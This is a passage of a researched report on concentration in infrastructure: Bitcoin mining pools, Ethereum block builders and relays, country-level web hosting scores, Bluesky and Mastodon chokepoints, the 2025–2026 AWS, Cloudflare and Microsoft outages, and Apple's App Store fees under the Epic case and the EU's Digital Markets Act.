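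Economies of scale concentrate the market further. Arnosti and Weinberg model them by dividing the reward in proportion to each operator's capacity raised to a power, α. If α is 1.1, an operator that doubles its capacity multiplies its claim on the reward by about 2.14. An operator then needs a share of at least 1 − 1/α, or about 9%, to cover its costs, so the market can support at most 11 operators, even if all have the same costs.

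Established operators can then keep out a rival with lower costs. For example, when α is 1.1 and 11 equal operators are already investing, a newcomer whose costs are about 8% lower may still stay out because it could not make a profit at any size.

Arnosti and Weinberg acknowledge that their model treats capacity as a single purchase and the value of the reward as fixed. Bitcoin's price changes constantly, and it might fall if people saw mining become too concentrated. They argue that a more detailed model would still predict concentration. But the proportional version probably overstates concentration because it assumes constant unit costs. A miner beside a hydroelectric dam can buy only so much cheap power before its unit costs rise.

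### Electricity, chips and mining pools

The model describes the owners of mining machines, about whom little is publicly known. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 2017 study that attributed more than half of the world's mining power to 11 large organisations. Those organisations may have had several cost advantages. A machine that cost about $2,000 in 2018 used roughly another $2,000 of electricity a year at US household prices, and large miners paid less for both.

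Cheap electricity also affects where people mine. In 2018 most mining took place in China, where underused hydroelectric plants sold some of the world's cheapest power. By the fourth quarter of 2025 the United States had 37.8% of Bitcoin's computing power, Russia 15.5% and China 14.1%, according to Hashrate Index estimates in TheCCPress' *US, Russia and China Controlled 67.5% of Global Bitcoin Hashrate*. National shares are weak evidence about ownership, because many separate companies can buy power in the same country.

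Miners also depend on specialised chips. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* calls Bitmain the world's dominant maker of them, though this is a judgement, not a measured market share. Bitmain also owns AntPool, one of the two largest pools. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) uses Bitmain as an example of a miner with a cost advantage. In the paper's model, this advantage can come from better equipment or cheaper energy, and it helps the miner become dominant.

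Figures for pools are much better, because a pool normally puts its name in the blocks it produces. Hashrate Index attributed 26.6% of the 1,008 blocks up to about 3 October 2026, roughly a week of blocks, to Foundry USA, 21.0% to AntPool, 16.4% to F2Pool, 9.8% to ViaBTC and 7.0% to SpiderPool. A single week can mislead, since luck alone typically moves a share the size of Foundry's by more than a percentage point. In mid-May, Hashrate Index had put Foundry at 31.6% and AntPool at 15.3%.

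Bitcoin mining pools are more concentrated than they used to be. b10c.me's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) estimated each pool's share of computing power from the pool names in blocks, averaged over 31 days. In May 2017, the two largest pools had less than 30% of the computing power and the six largest had less than 65%. By December 2023, these shares had risen to more than 55% and 90%.

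Counting pools by name may also understate the concentration. Several small pools sent their miners block templates (lists of transactions for the next block) that looked very similar to AntPool's. b10c.me assumed these pools were passing on AntPool's templates under their own names. If they are counted with AntPool, six producers made more than 95% of all blocks.

In *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?*, Kumar (2026) tested that grouping against the pools' behaviour in 124,395 blocks from June 2024 to November 2026. AntPool and eight pools with similar templates mined about 31% of these blocks. All eight accepted lower transaction fees within 11 days of AntPool doing so. But AntPool adopted four other rules in June 2025 that seven of the eight had not adopted by the end of the study.

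This makes it unlikely that the seven were simply relaying AntPool's current templates. Kumar suggests that they used older software, perhaps shared, that let an operator change the fee setting but not turn on the new rules. Counting the group as AntPool may therefore overstate AntPool's control, although common software would still make these pools less independent than one would assume from their separate names.

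Thousands of computers, called nodes, check Bitcoin transactions and pass them on. Most run software called Bitcoin Core, whose developers choose the default rules for which transactions a node will relay. But a transaction takes effect only when a pool puts it in a block, and because a pool controls its templates, it can include any valid transaction, even one that Core would not relay by default.

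Kumar compared the dates on which developers, pools and nodes adopted each rule. Kumar also compared each pool's blocks with other pools' blocks from the same period, to avoid mistaking a lack of suitable transactions for a refusal to mine them. Pools with half the computing power accepted transactions below the old minimum fee 43 days before Core released the lower default. The change needed only a new setting, and these transactions brought in 3.1% of the pools' fee income.

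Pools were much slower to support the four rules that AntPool's imitators never adopted. These rules help users of Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, recover their money safely. They required new code and brought in at most 0.016% of fee income. It took 8 to 20 months after Core's release for half of the computing power to support them.

Nodes could not block transactions that the mining pools wanted to include. When pools with half of the computing power had begun to accept large data-carrying transactions, 69% of reachable nodes still did not relay them by default, and the pools mined them anyway.

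### Ethereum's block builders

In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, replaced Bitcoin-style competition over machines and electricity with proof of stake, in which validators deposit Ethereum's currency, ether, and take turns proposing blocks. Arnosti and Weinberg had suggested in 2018 that such a system might reduce concentration, because the cost of buying a currency varies less from place to place than the cost of electricity.

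Whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block can also profit from them, for example by buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. Large validators with the best trading software could have earned more and grown faster than the rest. To prevent this, Ethereum developers separated proposing a block from building it. Specialist builders now assemble blocks and bid to have them chosen, and a validator can accept the highest bid without knowing anything about trading.

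Builders send their blocks to relays, which check each block and show a validator only a summary and the bid until the validator commits to the block. In May 2026, relays delivered 207,575 of Ethereum's 222,430 blocks, according to ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026). It counted the other 6.7% as built by validators themselves because no relay it monitored reported delivering them.

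No builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but three produced about 90% of blocks between October 2024 and August 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Builders first competed through fast networks and existing links with validators, then through better algorithms. The algorithms gave them no lasting advantage because rivals could study the public blockchain and copy whatever worked.

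From October 2023 the leading builders relied on exclusive order flow, streams of profitable transactions that traders sent to only one builder or a few. Zhang and colleagues identified these streams by comparing how each stream's payments were split among builders with the builders' overall market shares, so that a builder would not seem to have an exclusive deal just because it was large. They found 75 such streams, which supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue.

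Traders favour a builder that wins many blocks, and their transactions help it win more. This loop resembles preferential attachment. Keeping up in the auction is also expensive. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* reports that the number of competitive bids at one leading relay tripled in about two years from January 2023.

The best bid wins the whole reward, so a builder who bids even 0.001 ether less earns nothing. This resembles a very high α in Arnosti and Weinberg's model, because a slight advantage can bring a much larger share of the reward.

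Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from validators made concentration inevitable. They find that the leaders' market shares eventually stopped tracking their exclusive revenue, while small builders that obtained exclusive streams failed to grow, and infer that the leaders' size had become enough to protect them. But correlations between daily revenue and market share cannot show what caused what, and later events suggest that even a leading builder could lose its position quickly.

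Beaverbuild, one of the three leaders, moved its business to BuilderNet, a shared system it had launched with Flashbots and Nethermind. Greenfield Capital, an investment firm, found that many of Beaverbuild's exclusive suppliers went to Titan instead because it served them better. In a 24-hour count from late August 2026, MEV Watch credited Titan with 54.1% of blocks, Quasar with 19.4%, BuilderNet with 12.6% and Beaverbuild with 0.3%. The top three builders, a different group from before, still produced 86% of blocks.

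Titan's position may be stronger than its share of blocks suggests. Greenfield Capital estimates that Titan builds about half of blocks but receives 80–85% of the surplus that builders keep.

Ethereum's block builders are better evidence than Bitcoin's mining pools for the claim that decentralisation causes concentration. Developers separated block building from validation to protect small validators, and soon only a few large builders supplied most blocks. Without the change, however, block production might still have become concentrated among large validators with the best trading software. The evidence fits Nottingham's observation that efforts to decentralise often move centralisation elsewhere, but it does not show that total centralisation increased.

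### Relays and cloud hosting

Relays are concentrated too. MEV Watch attributed 28.7% of deliveries in its August count to Ultra Sound, 24.1% to Titan's relay and 36.4% to two relays run by bloXroute. These are shares of deliveries, not of blocks, and the relays reported more than two deliveries per block. Validators can connect to several relays at once, so if one fails or refuses a transaction, another can often deliver the block.

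That overlap limits a relay's power. MEV Watch, which campaigns against censorship, classifies both bloXroute relays as filtering out transactions covered by US sanctions. Such a transaction can still reach the blockchain through a neutral relay if a builder includes it and the validator uses that relay.

A planned upgrade called Glamsterdam would write the separation of builders and validators into Ethereum's rules. It was due to reach a test network on 26 October 2026 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*). The upgrade could make relays less important, but small builders would still lack the leading builders' order flow.

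The computers that run Ethereum, called nodes, also depend on cloud companies. In August 2022, Amazon's AWS, Hetzner and OVH hosted 69% of the Ethereum nodes in data centres, according to ForkLog's *Messari researchers flag centralisation of Ethereum and Solana nodes*. Since data centres held about 65% of all nodes, the three companies hosted roughly 45% of the network. By April 2024, their share of nodes in data centres was about 57%, according to Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, and AWS's share had fallen from 50% to 26%.

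The apparent decline may be partly due to how researchers count nodes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Network analytics* page notes that an upgrade to the program that searches for nodes noticeably changed some of its estimates in March 2023.

Counting validators instead of nodes makes the cloud companies look less important. According to Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum Really a World Computer*, Hetzner hosts 6.5% of validators and OVH 5.1%, while more than 10% use three US home internet providers. Validators matter more for Ethereum's reliability because the network stops finalising blocks if more than a third of them go offline. One node can serve many validators, so a cloud company's share of nodes doesn't show how close it comes to that threshold.

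The location of nodes can also matter legally. In 2022 the US securities regulator, the SEC, claimed authority over Ethereum transactions on the grounds that the United States hosted most of the network's nodes. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026) reports that Cambridge researchers found the United States hosted 31% of node activity and the European Union about 39%. Alexander Neumuller, who led the research, considers the current distribution healthy.

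### When customers can leave

Mining pools have less power over their members than their market shares suggest, because a miner can point its machines at another pool. Foundry mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and became the largest pool about a year later, with 17% of the network's computing power. According to b10c.me, some large US mining companies probably have enough machines to leave Foundry and mine alone.

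Miners can also choose transactions themselves. The OCEAN pool lets them build their own templates, and its share grew from less than 1% in April 2025 to about 3% in October 2026. However, Kumar found that miners still built too few templates to measure separately.

Miners who leave one pool can strengthen another by joining it. Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* that Binance would close its pool in November 2026 and that its miners were likely to move to larger ones. The immediate effect should be small, since Binance's pool mined only six of the 1,008 blocks that Hashrate Index counted in early October.

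Mining has moved between countries as well. China hosted most of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2018. It banned mining in 2021, and its share was about 14% in late 2025. Bitcoin kept working, so China's electricity was replaceable despite the country's large share. But the mining that remained in China suggests that the ban was hard to enforce, and the largest share passed to the United States.

Large suppliers can also benefit their customers. APNIC notes that mass production made cars and electricity affordable to many people for the first time. Ethereum's builders give small validators access to trading profits that would otherwise require expensive software and expertise.

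How much of a cost saving reaches users depends partly on how they pay. Bitcoin's protocol fixes the number of new coins paid to the miner of each block, so that payment does not fall when a miner's costs do. In the example, operator A's profit more than doubled when it cut its cost, but total capacity rose by only 4%.

The same equations describe companies that sell capacity to customers with a fixed total budget, in which case c* is the market price. A's 20% cost cut would then lower the price by 3.6%, from 1.375 to 1.325, but it would also raise A's share of the capacity sold from 27% to 40%.

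## How concentrated the internet's infrastructure is

In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, the five largest providers deliver 59% of the most popular websites. But Azerbaijan's largest provider delivers 42% of the most popular sites on its own and its second largest only 5%, whereas the top two in Hong Kong deliver 33% and 12%. A failure at the largest provider would therefore do more damage in Azerbaijan, even though the top five have the same combined share in both places. Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* to argue for a single score that takes every provider's share into account.

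### A score for centralisation

The score measures how far a country's web is from an imaginary one in which every site has a different provider. The imaginary web serves only as a zero point. Habib and colleagues measure the gap with the "earth mover's distance", which treats a set of numbers as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of piles into another. Each website is one unit of earth, which must be moved further if the site shares its provider with many others.

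Suppose there are C sites and provider i serves aᵢ of them. Each of those sites has to travel a distance of (aᵢ − 1)/C, which is the difference between its provider's size and a provider with one site, as a fraction of all sites. Adding up the distances for every site and dividing by C gives the score:

S = Σ(aᵢ/C)² − 1/C

For example, suppose one provider serves six of ten sites, another serves two, and two more serve one each. The six sites each travel 5/10, which adds up to 3.0, and the two sites each travel 1/10, which adds 0.2. The last two sites already have a provider to themselves, so they don't move. The total work is 3.2, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.32. If the providers instead serve four, three, two and one, the work is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0, and the score is 0.20.

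The sum of squares in the formula is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the measure of concentration used earlier for Bitcoin miners. With 10,000 sites, 1/C is only 0.0001, so the score and the HHI are nearly equal. The new derivation therefore adds little to the results, but it gives a reason for squaring the shares, and other researchers can adapt it, for instance by giving busy sites more weight. When there are many sites, the score is roughly the chance that two sites picked at random have the same provider.

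US competition authorities call a market competitive if its HHI is below 0.10 and highly concentrated if it is above 0.18. Habib and colleagues mention these thresholds for context but do not set a cut-off of their own. The authorities designed the thresholds to judge mergers, and a count of websites does not measure revenue.

### The popular web in 150 countries

Habib and colleagues used data from Google's Chrome browser to list the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries. Globally, the top 10,000 sites receive about 70–80% of web traffic. In May 2023 they recorded, for each of the 588,000 domains on these lists, which company's network delivered the site, which company ran its name servers (the machines that publish its address), and which certificate authority issued its security certificate. They also counted top-level domains (endings such as .com).

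The researchers measured from Stanford University, which could have distorted the results because large providers may direct visitors in different countries to different machines. In December 2024 they repeated the hosting measurement from volunteers' devices around the world, and the countries' scores were very similar to the original ones (a correlation of 0.96).

| Layer | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
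|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0.143 | Thailand, 0.355 | Iran, 0.041 |
| Name servers | 0.138 | Indonesia, 0.376 | Czechia, 0.039 |
| Certificate authorities | 0.201 | Slovakia, 0.330 | Taiwan, 0.131 |
| Top-level domains | 0.326 | United States, 0.585 | Kyrgyzstan, 0.147 |

In Thailand, Cloudflare delivers 60% of popular sites, which accounts for almost all of the country's hosting score. The United States is the median country, with a score of 0.14, and its largest provider delivers 29% of sites. Iran's largest provider delivers 14%. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, lists the scores for every country. By the US thresholds, hosting is highly concentrated in 33 countries and competitive in 32.

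The number of providers has little effect on the score. Thailand has 328, Iran 444 and the United States 834. The score depends mainly on the size of the largest few. Cloudflare is the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon is, and the two companies' combined share correlates strongly with a country's score (0.90). The use of other large global companies, such as Google, Akamai and Microsoft, has little relation to the score because sites are split among them.

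Some companies are important in only one country. SuperHosting.BG delivers 22% of Bulgaria's popular sites, so it contributes more to concentration there than Google or Akamai does, but it barely appears in global rankings.

Open standards alone cannot explain how concentrated a country's hosting becomes, because websites in Thailand and Iran use the same standards, yet Thailand's concentration score is almost nine times as high. Habib and colleagues suggest that language, history and politics affect which providers a country relies on, although their data cannot establish causes.

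Name servers are about as concentrated as hosting, partly because most sites get both from the same company. Cloudflare, for example, usually requires sites whose pages it delivers to use its name servers. Some of the concentration in name servers therefore results from site owners' choice of a company to host or deliver their pages.

Certificate authorities are more concentrated, and there are far fewer of them. The sites in the study used just 45, and seven large authorities covered 98% of sites. Slovakia and Czechia have some of the least concentrated hosting in the world but the two highest concentration scores for certificates, because so many of their sites use Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates. Some concentration may be good for security, since small authorities often struggle to meet the technical requirements.

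A new certificate authority also needs browser makers to trust it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several Western authorities stopped serving the country. Russia tried to set up a state authority, but the major browsers never accepted it. In the 2023 data, the seven large global authorities still covered 99.7% of Russia's popular sites.

For top-level domains, a high score can mean that a country's sites rely heavily on .com or on a domestic registry that runs the country's own ending. The United States has the highest score because 77% of its popular sites use .com, while Czechia comes fifth because its sites mostly use .cz. A low score doesn't mean that a site owner has more choice of registry, because each ending has only one, and leaving it means giving up the name.

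### Newer measurements

When Habib and colleagues repeated the hosting measurement in May 2025, most countries' scores had hardly changed. Brazil's rose the most, from 0.14 to 0.24, as Cloudflare's share there grew from 36% to 46%. Across all countries, Cloudflare's share rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Russia's score fell the most, from 0.055 to 0.050, while the share of its popular sites that used Russian providers rose from 50% to 56%. But the lists of popular sites had changed a great deal in two years, so some of these shifts may reflect changes in which sites people visited rather than site owners switching providers.

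A larger count from February 2026 covers the world's million most popular domains without dividing them by country. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) found that, among addresses with identifiable owners, 40.0% belonged to Cloudflare, 16.9% to Amazon and 2.3% to Fastly, the third-largest owner. The squares of the ten largest shares add up to about 0.19, just over the US threshold for high concentration. This figure is not strictly comparable with the country scores, because it is based on addresses, and a site with several addresses counts several times.

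The most popular sites depend less on Cloudflare than smaller sites do. Among the top thousand domains, Amazon had 32.0% of addresses and Cloudflare 14.5%. Across the full million, Amazon had 15.9% and Cloudflare 37.6% (these figures include addresses with no identified owner). Gundelach and colleagues think smaller sites choose Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans.

Those free plans block some automated visitors by default. Gundelach and colleagues visited the top 10,000 sites with automated browsers in four configurations, and 37% of the sites behind Cloudflare blocked at least one configuration, compared with 5% of those on Google's network. One company's default setting can affect who is able to read very many separately owned sites.

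*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) also applies the HHI to MCP, the open standard that connects AI agents to tools. Of the 179 public MCP servers tested, 76 responded. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of those 76, for an HHI of 0.74.

That number reflects the sample more than it reflects MCP. Sohail drew 150 of the 179 servers from one registry, Smithery, which also hosts the servers it lists. Smithery accounted for 56 of the 76 servers that responded. Of the other 20, at least nine used Cloudflare. If exactly nine did, the HHI for those 20 is about 0.28, which is still high but is based on very few servers.

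### What the score leaves out

Iran has the least concentrated hosting of the 150 countries, but its government has some of the world's strictest internet controls. In 2019 the government cut off about 96% of the country's networks for a week to hinder protests, and in 2026 Iran had the longest nationwide internet shutdown on record. The government could shut down access without a dominant hosting company because it could give orders to the companies that connect Iranians to the internet.

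Iranian companies deliver 64.8% of Iran's popular sites, one of the highest domestic shares in the study. Because there are many such companies, a site owner is protected if one fails or refuses to serve the site, but has little protection against a government that can order all of them to drop it. State control may have helped lower Iran's score, since foreign sites that Iranian networks block are less likely to become popular there.

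The score treats companies as unrelated even when the same government could give orders to all of them. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest score, 0.05, but Russian companies deliver a third of its popular sites and domestic companies only 4%, so a foreign state holds part of the power to give orders. In 145 of the 150 countries, US companies deliver a larger share of popular sites than companies from any other country.

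Common ownership would have the same effect. In the ten-site example with a 4-3-2-1 split, if one owner held the providers with three and two sites, the split would become 5-4-1. The score would rise from 0.20 to 0.32, the same as for the 6-2-1-1 split that looked much more concentrated.

A provider's share also does not measure how easily its customers could replace it. A Thai shop that uses Cloudflare to speed up its pages can choose among several rivals, so Cloudflare may have little power over that shop despite its 60% share. A site under constant attack has fewer alternatives.

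Finally, the study identifies only the company that delivers a page to the reader. When Cloudflare delivers a page, the original may be stored at Amazon, at a small local host or in the site owner's office. Two sites that use different delivery companies may therefore depend on the same cloud operator, and the score would not reflect it. The study also tested only each site's front page and did not trace the payment, log-in or database services behind it.

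### Mastodon, Bluesky and IPFS

Some newer social networks aim to avoid dependence on large providers. Mastodon is federated, meaning that its servers exchange posts through an open standard, ActivityPub. Bluesky is built on another open standard, the AT Protocol. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? compares the two by calculating the HHI for where users' data is kept. It also gives the Shannon index, a measure of diversity that rises with the number of servers and with how evenly users are spread among them.

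The result depends on which servers are counted together. The site groups Mastodon's two flagship servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, because the same organisation runs both, and it also groups the many data servers run by the Bluesky company. In *Are we decentralised yet?*, Belshaw concluded from the site's August 2025 chart that Bluesky was decentralised in theory but not yet in practice.

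Independent operators may still rent their machines from the same companies. Many Mastodon servers run in commercial data centres, as do many nodes of IPFS, a peer-to-peer system for storing and sharing files. As with Ethereum's nodes, a cloud company's share of the machines can overstate its power. Any IPFS node that holds a copy of a file can supply it, so losing a cloud company's nodes makes a file unavailable only if no other node has a copy. A Mastodon user whose server disappears, however, cannot simply fetch the account from another server.

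Bluesky divides the work of a social network among several kinds of service. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) describes how a personal data server stores everything a user posts, a relay gathers the data from all the servers, and apps use the relay's stream to show people their feeds. Anyone may run any of these parts. If the Bluesky company turned against its users, they could in principle move their data to other servers and use a copy of the app.

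For some time, critics worried most about relays, because a relay has to follow the whole network. An update to the protocol has since cut the cost of running one, and a Bluesky engineer has explained how to do it for about $34 a month, according to the newsletter *Bluesky Report*. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) still says that relays need substantial computing resources, while data servers are cheap.

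Costs also depend on how much a relay stores. According to a discussion on New Public, the community-run project Blacksky operates a relay that keeps its own copy of hundreds of gigabytes of data from more than 36 million accounts. Blacksky says it aims to stay independent of Bluesky's systems. Another newsletter, *ATmosphere Report*, judged that relays had become resilient enough and that harder problems were elsewhere.

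Identity is one of those problems. Bluesky gives each new user a permanent identifier, and a single directory, the PLC directory, records which server holds that user's data. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million identifiers in it. Users who move to another data server have to change their directory entry so that others can find their account, so even someone who avoids Bluesky's servers and relay relies on the directory. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Decentralized Social Media Platforms*, the identifiers still run through Bluesky's own infrastructure.

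*Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* identifies two chokepoints, the directory and the company's role as the main developer of the protocol. It also identifies a less visible one in Mastodon, whose developers control the interface that apps use to connect to it because that interface is not part of the ActivityPub standard. An HHI based on where users' data is kept would not reflect any of these three chokepoints.

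### Three large outages

Outages can reveal dependencies that surveys of websites miss, because services with no obvious connection fail at the same time. But they are imperfect evidence, because small hosting companies also fail, probably more often, and few people notice when the failures happen on different days. If a hundred companies are each down for one day a year, the total downtime is the same whether or not the days coincide, but when they do, customers have no working alternative.

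On 20 October 2025, a fault at US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted services around the world. *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026) cites an incident report that attributes the outage to a race condition, an error that occurs when the timing of two processes makes them interfere with each other. Two automated programs were updating the address record for DynamoDB, an AWS database, and left it empty. The database was still running, but other software could no longer find it.

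Problems continued for most of the day after engineers had restored the record, because other parts of AWS also used DynamoDB, including the system that starts new virtual machines. Some AWS functions elsewhere in the world also relied on US-EAST-1. Snapchat, the game platform Roblox and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were among the services that failed. Signal failed too. It is an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit, and many people choose it because it is independent of the big technology companies. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept adding blocks, but some Coinbase customers could not log in.

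Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started with a change to database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection system regularly sends to machines across its network. The larger file crashed the software that handles web traffic because it exceeded the software's size limit. Cloudflare has machines in hundreds of cities, but this didn't prevent the outage because they all received the same file.

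For about three hours, many sites returned errors, including the social network X and the AI chatbot ChatGPT. Downdetector, a site where people check whether other sites are down, was also affected. Many customers could not switch to Cloudflare's rivals during the outage, because Cloudflare's log-in page depended on another of its services that had failed.

The third outage hit Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in Windows, as configured on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service, Exchange Online. At the time, these servers were under extra load because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had shifted to them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with this load.

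The defect, which Microsoft had come across before, made overloaded servers stop responding, and the system automatically moved traffic away from them. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as a cascading failure. The disruption spread to Teams, the AI assistant Copilot, file storage, security software and printing, and it interrupted some operations at banks in Hong Kong. Businesses that had bought several Microsoft products could therefore lose both their email and the tools they might have used instead.

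Microsoft 365 email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Millward's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reported that more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, it was still monitoring a backlog of messages and had not declared the problem solved.

Email's open standard limited the damage. People whose mail did not pass through Microsoft could still write to one another, and a server that cannot deliver a message normally keeps it and tries again later. Office Watch reports that no email was lost, though it advised people to check that important messages had arrived. But Microsoft's customers could not reach the messages already in their mailboxes, and changing their MX records would have redirected only new mail.

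## App stores, payment networks and other gateways to users

Hosting firms and mail providers carry traffic between people who already know where it should go. The maker of a new product also has to reach users who have never heard of it, and get paid. Producers therefore depend on distribution gateways, the services products must pass through to reach users, such as app stores and payment networks. A gateway can have great power even when anyone is free to make a product and offer it there.

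### How a gateway gains power

Internet platforms let almost everything through, whereas record labels and publishers used to reject almost everything they received. With so much available and copying costing next to nothing, people's attention became scarce. According to The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control*, the main complaint about the internet by the mid-2000s was information overload. People could have used RSS readers, which collect new posts from sites the user picks, but most accepted the large platforms' offer to pick for them. Leaving later meant abandoning their community. The essay's writer sits on the board of Bluesky, which competes with those platforms, but even a defender of the platforms could accept this account of why people joined them.

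Most people carry one phone and get their apps from one store, while a developer usually sells in every store it can. A second store brings the developer new customers but does not replace those it would lose by leaving the first.

Suppose 40% of a developer's sales come through a store that takes a 30% commission. The commission costs the developer 12% of its total sales, but leaving would cost it 40%, so it stays. Developers could ruin the store by leaving together, but one that left alone would mostly hurt itself. A store can therefore have great power over developers even if its owner competes hard to sell phones.

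A gateway's owner can decide whether to admit a product, use ranking to make it easier or harder for users to find, charge a share of its revenue as fees, and remove it. Removing a product that already has users can hurt the producer more than refusing it at the start, because the producer has already spent the money to build it. A law that limits one of these powers may leave the others untouched.

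### Apple's commission and Epic's lawsuit

In most countries, iPhone owners can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple reviews each app before admitting it. According to Perkins Coie, Apple's original terms in the European Union (EU) set a 30% commission on purchases inside apps, or 15% for certain developers, and required developers to use Apple's payment system. The terms also banned developers from "steering" users to offers outside the app. That ban protected the commission, because developers could otherwise have directed users to lower prices on their own websites.

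Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, challenged these rules in the United States. In 2021 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered Apple to let developers add buttons and links to other ways of paying. The order did not mention commissions. In January 2024 Apple allowed the links but charged 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one, or 12% for small developers and longer-running subscriptions, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

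The right to link was worth very little, because a developer who used a link also had to pay someone to process the payment. If that cost 3%, the developer paid 30% in total, the same as Apple's standard commission, and risked losing customers on the way to the website.

On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in wilful contempt and barred it from taking any commission on linked purchases. That December the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It said Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, once the lower court had approved a rate.

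Apple then petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that a company cannot be in contempt for doing something the order never mentioned. It also argued that the order should not have covered other developers, such as Microsoft or Spotify, because Epic had not brought a class action (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*, drawing on press reports). On 30 June 2026 the court agreed to hear only the first argument.

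The fee case continues in the meantime. In August 2026 the Supreme Court paused it for about a day, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. When the pause ended on 13 August, Apple asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a commission of 15% on linked purchases, with 10% for subscription renewals and partner programmes and 5% for small developers. Epic says Apple's figures support a rate of zero. In mid-November they were still arguing over documents, and Apple was still collecting no commission on linked purchases.

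*32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft have asked the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling. The court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. If Epic wins, Gonzalez Rogers will set a fee based on costs. If Apple wins, it must still allow links but will have more room to charge for them. Indie Tooling cites coverage suggesting that something like the 27% fee could then return.

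### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has instead used legislation, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), to impose duties on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". Under the DMA, Apple has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones and let developers direct users to offers outside its App Store without charging the developers a fee.

Apple opened the iPhone to rival stores in 2024 but added a Core Technology Fee. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) explains that a developer on the new terms owed €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, beyond the first million. In April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act, fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers from steering users to offers outside its App Store. Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) reported that Apple lost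 in court on 8 July 2026. On 18 August Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, which has applied since 1 October.

Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* compares the new fees with those under the optional terms Apple had offered since the DMA took effect. The table also includes the 30% fee for developers who kept the original terms.

| How the user gets the app and pays | Earlier fee | Fee since 1 October 2026 | Reduced rate |
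|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 30% on the original terms, about 20% on the optional ones | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, another payment system in the app | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, link to a website | 7–15%, plus a further commission in some cases | 15% | 10% |
| Rival store or developer's website | €0.50 per first yearly installation above a million | 5% of digital sales | None |

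The top rate is four points lower for developers who had stayed on the original terms and about six points higher for those who had switched. In its *DMA Health Check*, the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members include Epic and Spotify, counted combined charges of up to 20% on links under the earlier terms. It also objected to a warning screen that discouraged users from following a link.

Apps that many people install but few pay for benefit most clearly. A developer with three million yearly installations outside the App Store would have owed €1 million under the old fee, even if the app earned nothing. Under the new terms, the developer owes 5% of its digital sales, so it would owe €1 million only if those sales reached €20 million. Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, told Xinhua that removing the installation fee could make competition fairer between developers with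 different business models.

Apple says the new terms settle its disagreements with the Commission. Eighteen organisations disputed this in an open letter reported in Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple's new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026). They wrote that the DMA requires steering to be free of charge and that 15% "is not zero". They also objected to the 5% commission on apps from outside the App Store, noting that Windows and Linux have no equivalent.

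A Commission spokesperson welcomed the terms and said the Commission would monitor them, but it had issued no formal decision by the time of the letter. Wolters Kluwer argues that the lack of a formal decision matters more than the exact rates, because a developer cannot easily challenge an informal understanding between a regulator and a company the way it could challenge a decision in court. Wolters Kluwer also notes that the Commission never imposed periodic penalties after its 2025 finding.

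The 15% fee on links is the same rate Apple had proposed to the American court five days earlier, although the American court considers what the links cost Apple, while EU law requires them to be free. Apple also kept control over which apps are allowed in the EU, where every app must still pass Notarization, a baseline check by Apple, even if users download it from a rival store or the developer's website.

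### The payment pressure on Steam and itch.io

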